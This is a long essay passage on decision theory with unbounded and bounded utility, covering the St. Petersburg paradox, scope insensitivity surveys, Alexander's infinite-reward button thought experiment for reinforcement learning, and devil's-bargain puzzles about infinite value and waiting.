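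A short rule such as "given the choice, let fewer people be tortured" answers the first objection because it applies even to numbers that nobody could write out, just as f(x) = 3x does.

But that rule only covers the original choice between n and 2n deaths. The second version also needs a rule about risk, such as "never accept a doubled death toll for a one-in-100,000 chance that nobody dies". This too is short enough for anyone to remember. However, someone who prefers n certain deaths to a 99.999% chance of 2n deaths should, by the same reasoning, prefer them to a 99.998% chance of 4n, and so on. After about 1.4 million doublings, the chance is one in a million, and she should let one person die for certain to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of 2 to the power 1.4 million deaths. The doubling can continue forever, so for any risk, however small, there is some death toll that she should sacrifice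 a person to avoid.

*The Lifespan Dilemma* describes the same kind of series for gains. Its speaker shares Ben's attitude to life and thinks that even 10 to the power of ten billion years would be short for all the experiences he could wish for. Each offer he receives slightly lowers his odds in return for a vastly longer life. If each trade multiplied his chance by 0.99999, the chance would halve after about 69,000 trades. Someone who accepted every offer would end up almost certain to die soon, even though each trade looked like a good bargain. The alternative, a utility with a ceiling, is also uncomfortable, because a person already close to that ceiling would refuse to pay a penny to exchange an 80% chance of an enormous lifespan for an 80% chance of one incomparably longer.

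People who endorse the rule about doubled death tolls may therefore reject it once they see what it implies. Their first answer is evidence that they find the principle attractive. Whether they act on it is a separate question, and most of the evidence on that comes from surveys about smaller numbers.

### When bigger numbers barely register

In a survey published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much their households would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, a second group 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the stated payment was a tenth higher for a hundred times as many birds.

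This is a well-known example of scope insensitivity, and researchers have argued about the survey ever since. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out that the questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, which makes them sound alike. The interviewers had also approached people in shopping malls, where they had little time to think about their answers. In 1997, Richard Carson, another economist, listed more than 30 surveys in which separate groups offered more money for a larger amount of a good. But these tests only show whether the payment rises at all. When Desvousges and two co-authors reviewed about a hundred such surveys in 2012, only around a third passed without qualification, and they argued that a statistically detectable rise could still be far too small.

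More recent work suggests that whether people respond to the number helped depends on what they are asked for. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reported four donation experiments with about 2,000 participants. They tried to make people think about numbers by asking what they would give to help one person, then a few more, and so on up to the whole group. These questions raised donations, but people still gave no more to larger groups than to smaller ones. In a fifth experiment, the researchers asked people to value a public programme instead, and the values rose with the number helped. A donation is a poor measure of how much someone values the outcome, since donors have limited money and many give until they feel they have done their share.

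Scope insensitivity doesn't look like a ceiling on utility, because a ceiling should appear at roughly the same level whatever numbers people are given. For birds, the answers were already flat between 2,000 and 20,000. But in 2004 Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich found that people shown photographs of pandas offered about as much to save one as four, while people shown dots offered more for four, so the offers can't have been a fixed function of the number of pandas.

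Another experiment, by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues in 1997, suggests that people judge a number relative to others presented with it. They asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. If the target disease killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000. If it killed 290,000, the median was 100,000. The orbitofrontal neurons that adapt to the range of values on offer behave similarly, although nobody has shown that they cause these answers.

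The dilemma also differs from the bird survey because people compare n deaths with 2n directly. The people who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds never saw the figure of 200,000. If they had seen both numbers, few would have said that saving 2,000 was as good as saving 200,000. Scope insensitivity is therefore compatible with a firm preference for n deaths over 2n, and it is weak evidence about how D behaves at very large n.

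### A game with an infinite expectation

The best-known argument about unbounded utility concerns money. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss k, you win 2ᵏ dollars: $2 on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance that the first head comes on toss k is 1/2ᵏ, so the expected prize is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

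Someone who cared only about expected winnings would give up any sum she had to play once, but hardly anyone would pay much.

Nicolas Bernoulli posed a version with a die in a letter of 1713, as Mattalia (2025), in *The Saint Petersburg Paradox and Its Solution*, recounts. Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728. The game takes its name from the academy in St. Petersburg that published the solution of Nicolas's cousin Daniel in 1738. Daniel Bernoulli proposed that a ducat adds less to a person's utility the more ducats she has, so that utility grows as the logarithm of wealth. For a player who starts with nothing, the expected logarithm of the winnings is then

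Σ k · ln 2 / 2ᵏ = 2 · ln 2 = ln 4,

which makes the game worth exactly $4.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that logarithmic utility, which has no upper bound, still gives an infinite expected utility if the prizes grow fast enough. Its success with the original game is therefore not a general defence of unbounded utility. In Mattalia's version of the argument, the prize for a first head on toss k is e raised to the power 2ᵏ, so the first five prizes are about $7, $55, $3,000, $9 million and $79 trillion. The logarithm of the kth prize is 2ᵏ and its probability is 1/2ᵏ, so each prize adds 1 to the expected utility and the sum is infinite.

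A flatter utility curve doesn't solve the problem if it has no upper limit. Some prize will still have a utility of at least 2, another at least 4, another at least 8, and so on. Offering these prizes on successive tosses gives a game with infinite expected utility. Only an upper limit rules out all such games, because the utilities can't keep doubling past it.

Ben, whose utility has no upper limit, values such a game more than any of its prizes. Whatever he won, he would give it back to play again. Each outcome has finite value, but he ranks the whole gamble as if its value were infinite, so no real number can represent it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, applied to gambles with finitely many prizes, don't cover this game. Menger's argument therefore gives Ben a reason to be unhappy with his preferences, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences differ from his.

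### What people pay

In *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, Hayden and Platt (2009) tested the game with real money. They gave 20 students at Duke University $5 or $10 each and waited a week, so that the students would think of the money as their own. The students then bid to play the game once. The researchers drew a price at random, and any student who had bid more than the price paid it and played. Their version started at $1 instead of $2, so every prize was half the usual amount. The median bid was $1.75.

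Another 220 people said how much they would pay to play an imaginary game. Their median bid was $1.50, and the most common was $1. About a quarter bid more than $2, and one person bid $50,000.

Hayden and Platt then capped the game at 3, 5, 8, 10 or 15 tosses. The expected prize rose from $2.50 for the shortest game to $8.50 for the longest, but the typical bid was always $1.50 or $2. When they varied the first prize between one cent and four dollars, bids changed in proportion. When they offered 10, 100 or 1,000 games in a row, people bid more *per game* the more games they could play.

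In *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008) offered 30 participants at the University of Magdeburg in Germany nine coin-toss games, which they could pay to play with their own money. The games allowed a maximum of one to nine tosses. A player whose first heads came on toss k won 2ᵏ euros, and a player who never got heads won nothing. The expected prize in euros equals the maximum number of tosses, and the price was always 25 cents less. After the participants had decided on all nine games, the experimenters drew one to play for real. For the one-toss game, 87 per cent were willing to pay €0.75. For the five-toss game, 53 per cent would pay €4.75, and for the nine-toss game only 17 per cent would pay €8.75. A player who buys the nine-toss game has about an 88 per cent chance of losing money.

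Mattalia asked almost 1,500 students in Turin about imaginary games that started at €1. One game ended without a prize if no head came in seven tosses, and its expected prize was €3.50. The groups' average offers for this game ranged from €1.54 to €3.38. Every group offered more for the unlimited game, but less than €8 on average. The possibility of a longer game therefore made some difference to these students, though it had made none to Hayden and Platt's respondents. However, the students were asked about the unlimited game right after the shorter one and were told that the limit had been removed, which may have suggested that they should offer more.

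### Why the bids are low

Perhaps people simply don't believe that anyone could pay the larger prizes. Suppose that the bank has 2²⁰ dollars, a little over a million, and pays that amount if the first head comes on toss 20 or later. Each of the first 20 tosses still contributes one dollar to the expected prize, and all the later ones together add only one more:

20 + 2²⁰ × (1/2²⁰) = $21.

As Cox and colleagues note, even if the bank holds 2²⁵ dollars, about $34 million, the expected prize is only $26. We therefore don't need an unusual theory of value to explain why someone would refuse to pay $1,000 to play.

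This makes the expected prize finite, but people bid much less than $21. With a first prize of $1, the equivalent figure is $10.50, six times the median bid of Hayden and Platt's students. Disbelief also cannot explain why people refused the nine-toss game in Magdeburg, where the top prize was €512, or why bids stayed below the expected prize in games with only a few tosses. Of the 254 comments Hayden and Platt collected, about 3 per cent mentioned distrust or the limits of anyone's wealth.

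Bounded utility is a worse explanation of the bids than its place in the history of the problem suggests. Cramer proposed that any sum above 2²⁴ crowns gives no more pleasure than 2²⁴ crowns, which makes the game with a first prize of one crown worth 13 crowns. To get down to Hayden and Platt's median of $1.75 by this method, the ceiling would have to be $3:

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 1.75.

People will bid only a few dollars to play the St. Petersburg game, but any ceiling on how much they can value money must be far higher than that, since nobody is indifferent between $3 and $3,000. A logarithmic utility curve, which has no ceiling, does better, but it still values the game at 4 ducats for a player who owns 100 and 6 for one who owns 1,000.

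Another experiment counts against explanations that rely on the shape of the utility curve. Hayden and Platt cite work by Eike Kroll and Bodo Vogt in which the waiting time doubled instead of the prize. People usually like to gamble on waiting times, so a utility curve that fits their other choices predicts that they would be keen to play, but they still put a low value on the game.

Hayden and Platt propose that people judge the game by its median payoff. In their version, half of all games pay $1 and the other half pay $2 or more, so the median lies between $1 and $2. It stays there if the game ends early, and it doubles if the first prize doubles. If a person plays many games, occasional long runs of tails raise the median of her average winnings. The bids match these predictions, although people overbid somewhat for 100 and 1,000 games. About 41 per cent of the comments mentioned the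 chance of particular outcomes, which loosely fits the proposal.

A close rival is the expectation heuristic, in which people expect the first head on the second toss and bid the prize for that toss. Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave (1989), in *Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found that bids by both experts and novices fitted it. It predicts a bid of $2 in Hayden and Platt's game, slightly above what they observed. It also predicts that bids stay the same when people play repeatedly, but Hayden and Platt found that they changed.

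Hayden and Platt also treat the effect of repetition as evidence against curved utility. They argue that extra money matters less the more a person has, so she should offer less per game when she can play many. This is wrong for Bernoulli's curve, because good and bad luck partly cancel over many games, which appeals to a risk-averse player. A player who starts with nothing and has logarithmic utility values one game at $2 but two games at about $2.41 each. Bids per game that rise with the number of games therefore don't count against Bernoulli, though his values for a single game are still too high for anyone with savings.

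Outside this game, people do not look only at medians. The median winnings from a lottery ticket are zero, yet millions of people buy tickets. Hayden and Platt do not claim that their rule applies to other gambles.

### Chances too small to count

Nicolas Bernoulli's own explanation was that people treat sufficiently unlikely events as impossible. If a player ignores everything less likely than 1 in 32, a game with a first prize of one ducat is worth 2.5 ducats. Neugebauer, in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, revives this idea and tests it by limiting the number of tosses. Once the game was long enough, allowing more tosses no longer changed what people would pay, so he concludes that they neglect the rarer outcomes. The cut-off is less clear. Neugebauer puts it at 1 in 64 in one place and 1 in 16 in another, while Mattalia, describing the same experiments, gives 1 in 32.

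People cannot have a general habit of ignoring chances below a cut-off as high as any of these. They insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 1 in 64. The historian Edward Gibbon asked whether we would feel easy if our name were on one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery to choose a victim for immediate death. In many experiments, people give small chances too much weight. The rule's results also depend on how someone describes the outcomes. In a raffle with 100 tickets and 100 different prizes, each prize has a chance of 1 in 100, and a person who ignored every such chance would expect to win nothing.

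How people picture the tosses may also matter. *Alternation bias and reduction in St. Petersburg gambles* (Kaivanto and Kroll, 2014) compared a shortened game, described toss by toss, with a list of the same prizes and their chances. People valued the list more highly, even though the two gambles are identical. One possible reason is that many people expect a coin to alternate and feel that a head is due after several tails, which makes long runs seem rarer than they are. They may still know the odds. All 20 of Hayden and Platt's paying players gave the correct chances of the prizes up to $64.

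Ignoring chances below any fixed cut-off, even one in a trillion, would be enough to answer Menger's argument. Only finitely many tosses would then count, so the game would have a finite value however fast the prizes grew. Neugebauer points out that Menger himself proposed such a cut-off. His argument can therefore be answered either by putting a ceiling on utility or by ignoring small enough chances. Ben could ignore small chances and keep his unbounded utility, but he would no longer be ranking gambles by expected utility.

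The same habit weakens the dilemma of n or 2n deaths. The Comte de Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, thought that people could disregard any chance below 1 in 10,000, because that was about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, and such a man gives it no thought. The chance that nobody dies in the dilemma is ten times smaller than Buffon's threshold. Someone who rounds it down to zero sees a choice between n and 2n certain deaths, and she will pick n every time, even if her utility is bounded like Ann's.

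## An infinite reward for waiting: the red and the blue button

The largest prizes in the St. Petersburg game are very unlikely, so people may bid low more because of the odds than because of the prizes. Samuel Alexander's *The Archimedean trap* (2020) describes a thought experiment in which every reward is certain and getting a larger one only requires a longer wait.

Alexander works on reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, receives a reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The reward is traditionally a real number. In his example, the agent has a red button and a blue one. Red always pays 1. Blue pays only on presses whose number is a power of two (the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on). Each blue payout is ω (omega), the smallest infinite ordinal, which is larger than every whole number. Pressing red delays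 the next blue payout but doesn't reset the count of blue presses.

Blue seems to be the right choice at every point, because the next infinite reward is always a finite number of presses away and the agent gives up only a finite amount of red reward to get it.

### Why a million is not enough

Alexander anticipates the objection that a large finite number would work as well as an infinite reward. It does when each button always gives the same reward. If one button gives a million units of pleasure and another gives 0.1, an agent will learn to press the first, just as it would if the first gave infinite pleasure. But the blue button's rewards come further and further apart.

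Suppose each blue payout is worth 1,000,000 instead of ω. The table compares some of the payouts with what the agent would have earned by pressing red during the same wait. The times assume one press a second.

| Blue press that pays | Presses since the last payout | Length of the wait | Gain over pressing red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 512 | 9 minutes | 999,488 |
| 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 6 days | 475,712 |
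| 2,097,152 | 1,048,576 | 12 days | −48,576 |
| 2,147,483,648 | 1,073,741,824 | 34 years | −1,072,741,824 |

The payout at press 1,048,576 is still worth the wait, but the next one takes another 1,048,576 presses and gives only 1,000,000, and each later one takes even longer. An agent that wants the highest total should therefore press blue 1,048,576 times, collecting 21 payouts, and press red from then on. If it keeps pressing blue, an agent that has pressed only red will catch up after 25 million presses and then stay ahead.

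A larger finite reward only postpones the switch, because the waits will eventually exceed any finite number the designer chooses. With rewards of a billion, the agent switches after about 1.07 billion presses.

However, this depends on the agent being able to keep pressing without limit. If it will make at most N presses, the designer can set each payout at N + 1. One extra payout is then worth more than all the red presses the agent could make, so the agent ranks its plans as it would with ω. A finite number can also replace ω whenever the agent chooses from a finite list of plans, each with finitely many payouts and a finite amount of red reward. Any number above the largest difference in red reward between those plans will work.

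### Raising the payouts

A critic could also let the rewards grow with the wait. If press 2ʲ gives a reward of 1,000,000 × 2ʲ, each reward after the first comes to two million per press spent waiting for it. Blue is then always better than red, although every reward is finite.

Alexander replies that the critic is now writing the correct actions into the reward, which is possible only because the two buttons are simple enough to understand completely. He argues that nobody could work out suitable rewards in advance in the complicated settings where general intelligence would be useful.

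The designer who writes ω also builds an answer into the reward, since he has decided that no number of red presses is worth a payout. But he needs to know much less than the critic does. If the payouts come on presses 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, he has nothing to correct. The critic, who still expects powers of two, doubles each reward. Blue then stays ahead for a long time, but the payout at press 3³⁶ is worth about 69 quadrillion, and waiting for it means giving up about 100 quadrillion red presses.

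Growing payouts also change how the agent compares one payout with another. In the original task, all payouts are equally good. Under the critic's scheme, the agent values the payout at press 1,048,576 as much as 1,048,576 copies of the first, so it would wrongly refuse to trade that payout for ten payouts now.

### Adding up an endless run

If the run never ends, red's total is infinite too, because 1 + 1 + 1 + … eventually passes every finite number. With a single symbol for infinity, endless red and endless blue are both worth ∞, and the agent has no reason to prefer blue. To rank them, we need to tell infinite totals apart.

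Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, does this with the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. An endless sum gets its value from the sequence of its running totals. For red presses these are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord calls the resulting infinite number ω, which he notes differs from the ordinal ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is exactly 2ω.

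If each blue payout is worth this ω, the first one alone equals the total from pressing red forever, so blue's total is much higher. But some infinite numbers are smaller than ω. One is the square root of ω, which corresponds to the sequence √1, √2, √3 and so on, and is still larger than every finite number. Suppose each blue payout is worth √ω. After n presses, blue has paid out roughly log₂ n times, so its entry in the sequence of totals is roughly √n × log₂ n. The exact figure is below n, which is red's total, for every n above 36. Endless red therefore has the higher total, even though each blue payout is worth more than any finite number of red presses. To know which button is better, we need to know how the infinite reward compares with an endless series of ordinary rewards.

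It is also unclear when the agent should start pressing blue. If one agent starts at once and another presses red once before changing to blue, then at most moments the two have had equally many payouts and the second is ahead by 1. The second agent falls a payout behind only when the total number of presses is a power of two (2, 4, 8 and so on), and it catches up on the next press. Similarly, pressing red twice first is better than pressing it once at almost every moment, and three times is better than twice. An agent that kept following this reasoning would never press blue.

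### What discounting does

Designers of reinforcement-learning agents usually avoid these endless totals by discounting. They multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, an endless run of red is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

An infinite payout multiplied by any positive real number is still infinite, so pressing blue is better however long the wait. The agent also has a reason to start immediately, because by delaying one press it would lose a hundredth of each infinite payout, which no amount of red reward could make up for.

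Discounting makes finite substitutes for the infinite reward fail much sooner. If each payout is again 1,000,000, then after blue press 1,024 the next payout is another 1,024 presses away. Its present value is about 34, while pressing red in the meantime is worth almost 100, so the agent switches to red then instead of after a million presses. The critic's growing payouts keep the agent pressing blue only until press 2,048. A payout would need more than 4,500 digits to make a wait of 1,048,576 presses worthwhile.

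So the example works best with discounting, but discounting is controversial when the rewards represent what is good rather than just train a machine. Ord regards discounting as one workaround for the difficulty of handling endless totals, and he thinks his method undermines this reason for it. Anyone who agrees with him and gives the future full weight has to say which infinite number each payout is worth and deal with the agent that never starts.

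### Tasks that resemble the blue button

Alexander also gives a more practical example. He cites a survey by Wirth and colleagues, who say that a machine planning cancer treatment should avoid a patient's death whatever the alternative. Standard algorithms can't handle an infinitely negative reward, so designers have to pick an arbitrary finite penalty for death. Alexander imagines a robotic surgeon with an endless series of bad procedures to choose from, each worse than the last by at least some fixed amount, but all much better than killing the patient. No finite penalty works here, because the steps eventually add up to more than the penalty, and some procedure would then score as worse than death.

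A real surgeon has a finite list of procedures, so a large enough finite penalty would rank death below all of them. An infinite penalty would also have the same problem under risk as lexical rankings, because the slightest difference in the chance of death would outweigh any amount of pain or disability.

Alexander offers a task from mathematics for readers who doubt that medicine has the required structure. The agent writes theories and receives applause according to their logical strength. There is an endless series of theories, each significantly stronger than the last, and another theory significantly stronger than all of them. He accepts that the task may look contrived, but argues that a generally intelligent agent should at least be able to attempt it.

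Psychologists use something close to the blue button to measure how much people and animals want a reward. On a *progressive ratio* schedule, the reward stays the same while the work required for it keeps rising. In *The Effects of Acute Dopamine Precursor Depletion on the Reinforcing Value* (O'Hara, Keyes and colleagues, 2016), women could press computer keys to earn three-minute turns at an exercise game. The first turn took 25 presses and each later one took 1.8 times as many as the last, up to 4,959 for the tenth. In *Early Alterations in Operant Performance and Prominent Huntingtin Aggregation*, rats pressed a lever for food pellets. The number of presses per pellet doubled after every third pellet, and the rats eventually stopped pressing.

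The breakpoint is the last requirement that a person or animal completes. Someone who valued the reward infinitely would have no breakpoint, but no experiment can run long enough to establish that. A woman who earned all ten turns at the exercise game would have shown that the last one was worth 4,959 key presses to her.

These tasks have no red button, since the alternative to working is to do nothing. A closer match to the two-button choice is the experiment in *Human's choices in situations of time-based diminishing returns* (Hackenberg and Axtell, 1993), where adults chose between points that always took the same time to earn and points that took five seconds longer each time.

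### A person at the buttons

Suppose a 20-year-old woman presses the blue button once a second without ever sleeping. At 88, after 68 years, she reaches press 2³¹ and receives her 32nd payout. The next would come when she was 156. A lifetime therefore holds about 32 payouts, half of them in the first nine and a half hours.

It is hard to say what those payouts could be. They can't be moments of infinitely intense pleasure if the strength of a feeling depends on a finite number of neurons. Eternal happiness might be infinitely good in total, but she would get it with her first press, and it is unclear what a second payout could add.

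A good that she ranks above money is a better candidate. Suppose each red press pays her one dollar and each blue payout saves a child's life. If she ranks lives first and uses money only to break ties, she should keep pressing blue as long as she might live to see another payout. But this assumes that money can't save lives. If a charity can save a child for $10,000, a blue payout is worth 10,000 red presses even to someone who cares only about children's lives. She should switch to red after blue press 16,384, about four and a half hours in, and donate her earnings to the charity. A blue payout can be worth infinitely many red presses only if the money from red can't buy the same good.

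If she keeps pressing until she is 88, the longest wait she has sat through is 34 years, or 1,073,741,824 presses. Anyone who valued a payout at 1.1 billion red presses would have done the same, so even a whole life at the blue button could not show that she valued a payout infinitely. The buttons can measure a finite value quite well, though. If she leaves after press 1,048,576, a payout is probably worth between 524,288 and 1,048,576 red presses to her.

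She may not have been weighing the rewards at all. She could have been following a short rule, "always press blue", because she had promised to or because someone told her to. Her choices would look the same as those of someone who valued each reward infinitely. To tell the two apart, we would have to change the rewards. If the red button began to give a reward of ω on every press, someone who wanted the rewards would switch to red at once, while someone who was only following the rule would keep pressing blue.

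Hackenberg and Joker (1994), in *Instructional versus schedule control of humans' choices in situations of diminishing returns*, studied whether instructions or payoffs governed the choices of four adults who could earn points after either a fixed wait or a lengthening one. Habit may also keep people working. In the exercise experiment, O'Hara and colleagues tested 17 women who had recovered from anorexia and 15 who had never had an eating disorder. Each woman did the task twice, once after a drink that lowers dopamine production. The drink reduced how much work the comparison women would do for exercise, but it made no significant difference to the recovered women. The researchers propose that the recovered women's drive to exercise had become more like a habit or compulsion, largely independent of dopamine. The groups were small and this is only one interpretation, but it is a reason not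 to treat persistence as a direct measure of value.

The woman's motive doesn't matter to a formalist about utility. If she would choose blue however long the wait, only infinite utilities can represent her choices, whether they come from a rule, a habit or a strong desire. A realist would want to know her motive, because he takes utility to measure something in her mind.

### A forecast about artificial intelligence

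In his October 2020 paper, Alexander concluded from such examples that traditional reinforcement learning would probably not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can take on roughly the full range of tasks that people can. He argued that such a machine should be able to attempt tasks with infinitely better and worse outcomes, and that real-valued rewards misrepresent those tasks.

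This argument infers too much about what an agent can understand from the reward that trained it. Suppose a designer trains a program on thousands of written problems, giving it a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the program learns to reason well, it may read a description of the two buttons and answer "blue", even if training included no similar problem. It would not need a reward of ω, just as a person can understand the task without ever having received anything infinite. Alexander could reply that the designer still has to know the correct answers to the training problems. But the designer doesn't have to foresee this particular task, and Alexander's complaint about rewards that grow with the wait was that they require such foresight.

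Alexander describes two ways around the obstacle. One is to take rewards from a number system that includes infinite values. The other is to tell the agent which of two courses of action is better without giving it any numbers. For the buttons, ranking blue above red would be enough. Alexander and Pedersen later extend the complaint about real numbers to the measurement of intelligence in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*.

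Since 2020, developers have used reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards to help train language models that write complex software and solve research-level mathematics problems. Researchers disagree about whether any of these systems is generally intelligent, but real-valued rewards have been much less of an obstacle than the forecast suggested.

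## Rewards that keep growing while one waits

The blue button gives rewards repeatedly. A different problem arises when there is only one prize and it keeps improving until the agent takes it. Most fine wines get better for some years and then spoil, but in 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined one that gets better forever and asked when to drink it (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013).

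A mortal owner should open the bottle before she dies. But suppose she lives forever and loses nothing by waiting. Whatever day she picks, the next day would be better. If she always waits for the better day, she never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it on any day.

Ann's utility has a ceiling, but she can still have no best day to drink the wine. Suppose its quality on day n is n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 on the first day, 0.67 on the second, and never reaches 1. Each day is better than the last, but her choice of day matters less as time goes on, because by day 99 she can have 99 per cent of what any wait could give her. If the quality were n instead, there would always be a later day when the wine was twice as good.

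Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) make a similar point in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* about someone whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. If her utility has an upper limit, they can advise her to name a very large number of years. If it rises in proportion to the years she lives, they can only rank her possible answers, with longer lifespans above shorter ones.

### The devil's offer

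In 1988 Edward Gracely described a case in which waiting is harmful. As Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012) retells it, Ms. C is in hell, and the devil lets her gamble once for a place in heaven. If she loses, she stays in hell forever. Her chance of winning is 1/2 if she plays on day 1, 2/3 on day 2, and n/(n + 1) on day n, but each day she waits is another day of torment.

By waiting from day n to the next day, she raises her chance by

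(n + 1)/(n + 2) − n/(n + 1) = 1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)).

On day 365 her chance of reaching heaven is about 0.9973, and waiting another day would add 1/(366 × 367), or about 1 in 134,000. If heaven is infinitely good, even that small increase seems infinitely valuable, while one more day in hell is only finitely bad. So she should wait. The same reasoning applies every day, so she never plays. Gracely called this self-defeating, since she would stay in hell forever to improve her chances of leaving it.

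The argument depends on how we multiply infinity by a probability. If there is only one infinite value, ∞, then half of ∞ is ∞ and 99.73 per cent of ∞ is also ∞, so waiting doesn't improve the gamble. The hyperreal numbers that Ord uses distinguish these two products. If heaven is worth ω, an extra chance of 1 in 134,000 is worth about ω/134,000, which is still infinite, so Ms. C has a reason to wait. Ord does not offer his method as a solution to puzzles about endless choice, and here it makes the puzzle harder to dismiss.

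Suppose Ms. C values heaven at 1,000,000 days of relief from torment. Another day in hell is then worth it only if it adds more than one in a million to her chance of heaven. Waiting on day 998 adds 1/(999 × 1,000), which is slightly more than that, but waiting on day 999 adds only 1/(1,000 × 1,001), which is slightly less. She should therefore play on day 999, when her chance is 99.9 per cent.

She loses little if she picks the wrong day. If she played on day 100 instead of the best day, she would lose less than 1 per cent of the gamble's value. The best day is close to the square root of heaven's value in days, so it moves slowly as that value rises. If heaven were worth a trillion days, she should play on day 999,999, after about 2,700 years.

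### What keeps Ms. C in hell

An infinite prize does not trap her by itself. If the devil announced that his offer would end after day 10,000, she would wait until then and play, however good heaven was. She doesn't even need a fixed deadline. Suppose there is a chance h each day that the devil withdraws the offer before the next. If she waits on day n, her chance of heaven changes from n/(n + 1) to

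(1 − h) × (n + 1)/(n + 2),

which is an improvement only while h × (n + 1)² is less than 1. If h is one in a million, days 999 and 1,000 give her the same chance, so she should play on day 999 and save herself a day of torment. This is the same day as when heaven was worth a million days and the devil was perfectly reliable, although heaven is now infinitely good.

So Ms. C is trapped only if the offer is certain to last forever. The value of heaven matters because each day of waiting harms her, and if the prize were finite, the gain from waiting another day would eventually be too small to make up for that harm. Waiting does the wine's owner no such harm, so a bounded improvement is enough to keep the owner waiting.

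Her deciding afresh each day also matters. If she had to choose a day as soon as she arrived in hell, no answer would be best, since day 1,001 is better than day 1,000. But almost any large number would give her an excellent chance of heaven. She gets the worst result only because she can always put off the decision again.

### Plans and promises

Arntzenius and colleagues tell a story in which a man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell to earn two days in Heaven. He accepts, and at the end of the day God makes the same offer again, while still owing him the first two days. After the man has spent a thousand days in Hell, God owes him two thousand in Heaven. But he accepts every offer, so he never reaches Heaven. He made the mistake of judging each offer without considering which later offers he would accept.

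They then describe a case without this mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes a finite number, nothing happens to her. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden, which she would hate far more than missing some apple. Whichever other pieces she takes, taking piece 1 gives her more apple and doesn't affect whether she is expelled. The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all and God expels her.

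If Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues see no reason for her to take every one. Choosing the best option for each part gives the best whole when the options are finite, but this can fail when they are infinite. If she instead decides about one piece at a time and can bind herself to stop after a million pieces, or some other large number, she should do so. If she can't bind herself, and is sure that no choice she makes now will influence her later ones, they conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece, even though the outcome is unfortunate for her.

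Ms. C could likewise bind herself to play on day 1,000. Just resolving to play then would not help, because on day 1,000 waiting another day will look better for the same reason as before. But occasional lapses would help Ms. C, whereas Eve would end up taking infinitely many pieces if she had even a tiny, independent chance of giving in each time. If Ms. C has a one-in-a-million chance each day of losing patience and playing, she will almost certainly play eventually, after about 2,700 years on average. Her overall chance of losing the gamble is then only about 1 in 78,000.

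In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) suggests rejecting the idea that a decision rule is blameless if it ruins only people who can't bind themselves. He argues that this idea has surprising consequences in other debates about decision theory. According to *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, the people in such cases have no obvious flaw in their preferences, yet someone could lead them through a series of trades that leaves them worse off, even though they approve each one. Critics usually make this charge against people with circular preferences.

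### Ceilings and good enough

A ceiling on utility seems a simpler solution, since heaven would then have a finite value and Ms. C could work out when to play. Arntzenius and colleagues regard this as a last resort. They think someone could coherently give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if that life were long enough. Ord objects that a ceiling also changes how we should value ordinary finite outcomes. For instance, the value of creating another happy life would have to depend on how many others there were. A ceiling also leaves the owner of the wine with no best day to drink it.

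Ms. C could instead settle for a chance that is good enough. In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote argues that a rational person may seek less than the best for herself, and may sometimes turn down something better. This is controversial when the best option is available, because she seems to have no reason to refuse it. But Ms. C has no best option, so if choosing less than the best were always irrational, she would be irrational whichever day she played, and also if she never played.

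Some philosophers accept that conclusion, but it doesn't help her choose. If she settles for good enough, she at least gets out of hell, but she still has to decide whether 99 per cent is good enough or whether to hold out for 99.9.

### Trading survival for a longer life

*The Lifespan Dilemma*, discussed earlier, leads to a similar problem in a finite number of steps. Someone has an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years and will otherwise die within the hour. For a penny, a trader offers him a 79.99992% chance of living 10^(10^(10^10)) years. Each later trade is free, and again cuts his chance by one part in a million while making the promised number of years 10 to the power of the previous number. After about 2.3 billion trades, his chance of surviving the hour is one in 10^1000. The trader then offers him his original gamble back for another penny, and he accepts, so he has paid two pennies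 to end up where he started.

Yudkowsky admits that the argument behind the dilemma confuses him. He credits it to Wei Dai, who used it against unbounded utility. One reader advised Yudkowsky to refuse some step arbitrarily, since the brain's motives need not form a consistent whole. But the trader then offers a far larger increase in lifespan for a cut of only one part in ten billion in the chance of survival. Anyone who refuses this offer turns down a better bargain than the ones he already accepted.

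*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) turns this kind of story into a general argument. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ten-year ticket that works with probability 0.999, then for a 100-year ticket that works with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades she holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is less than one in 10²¹.

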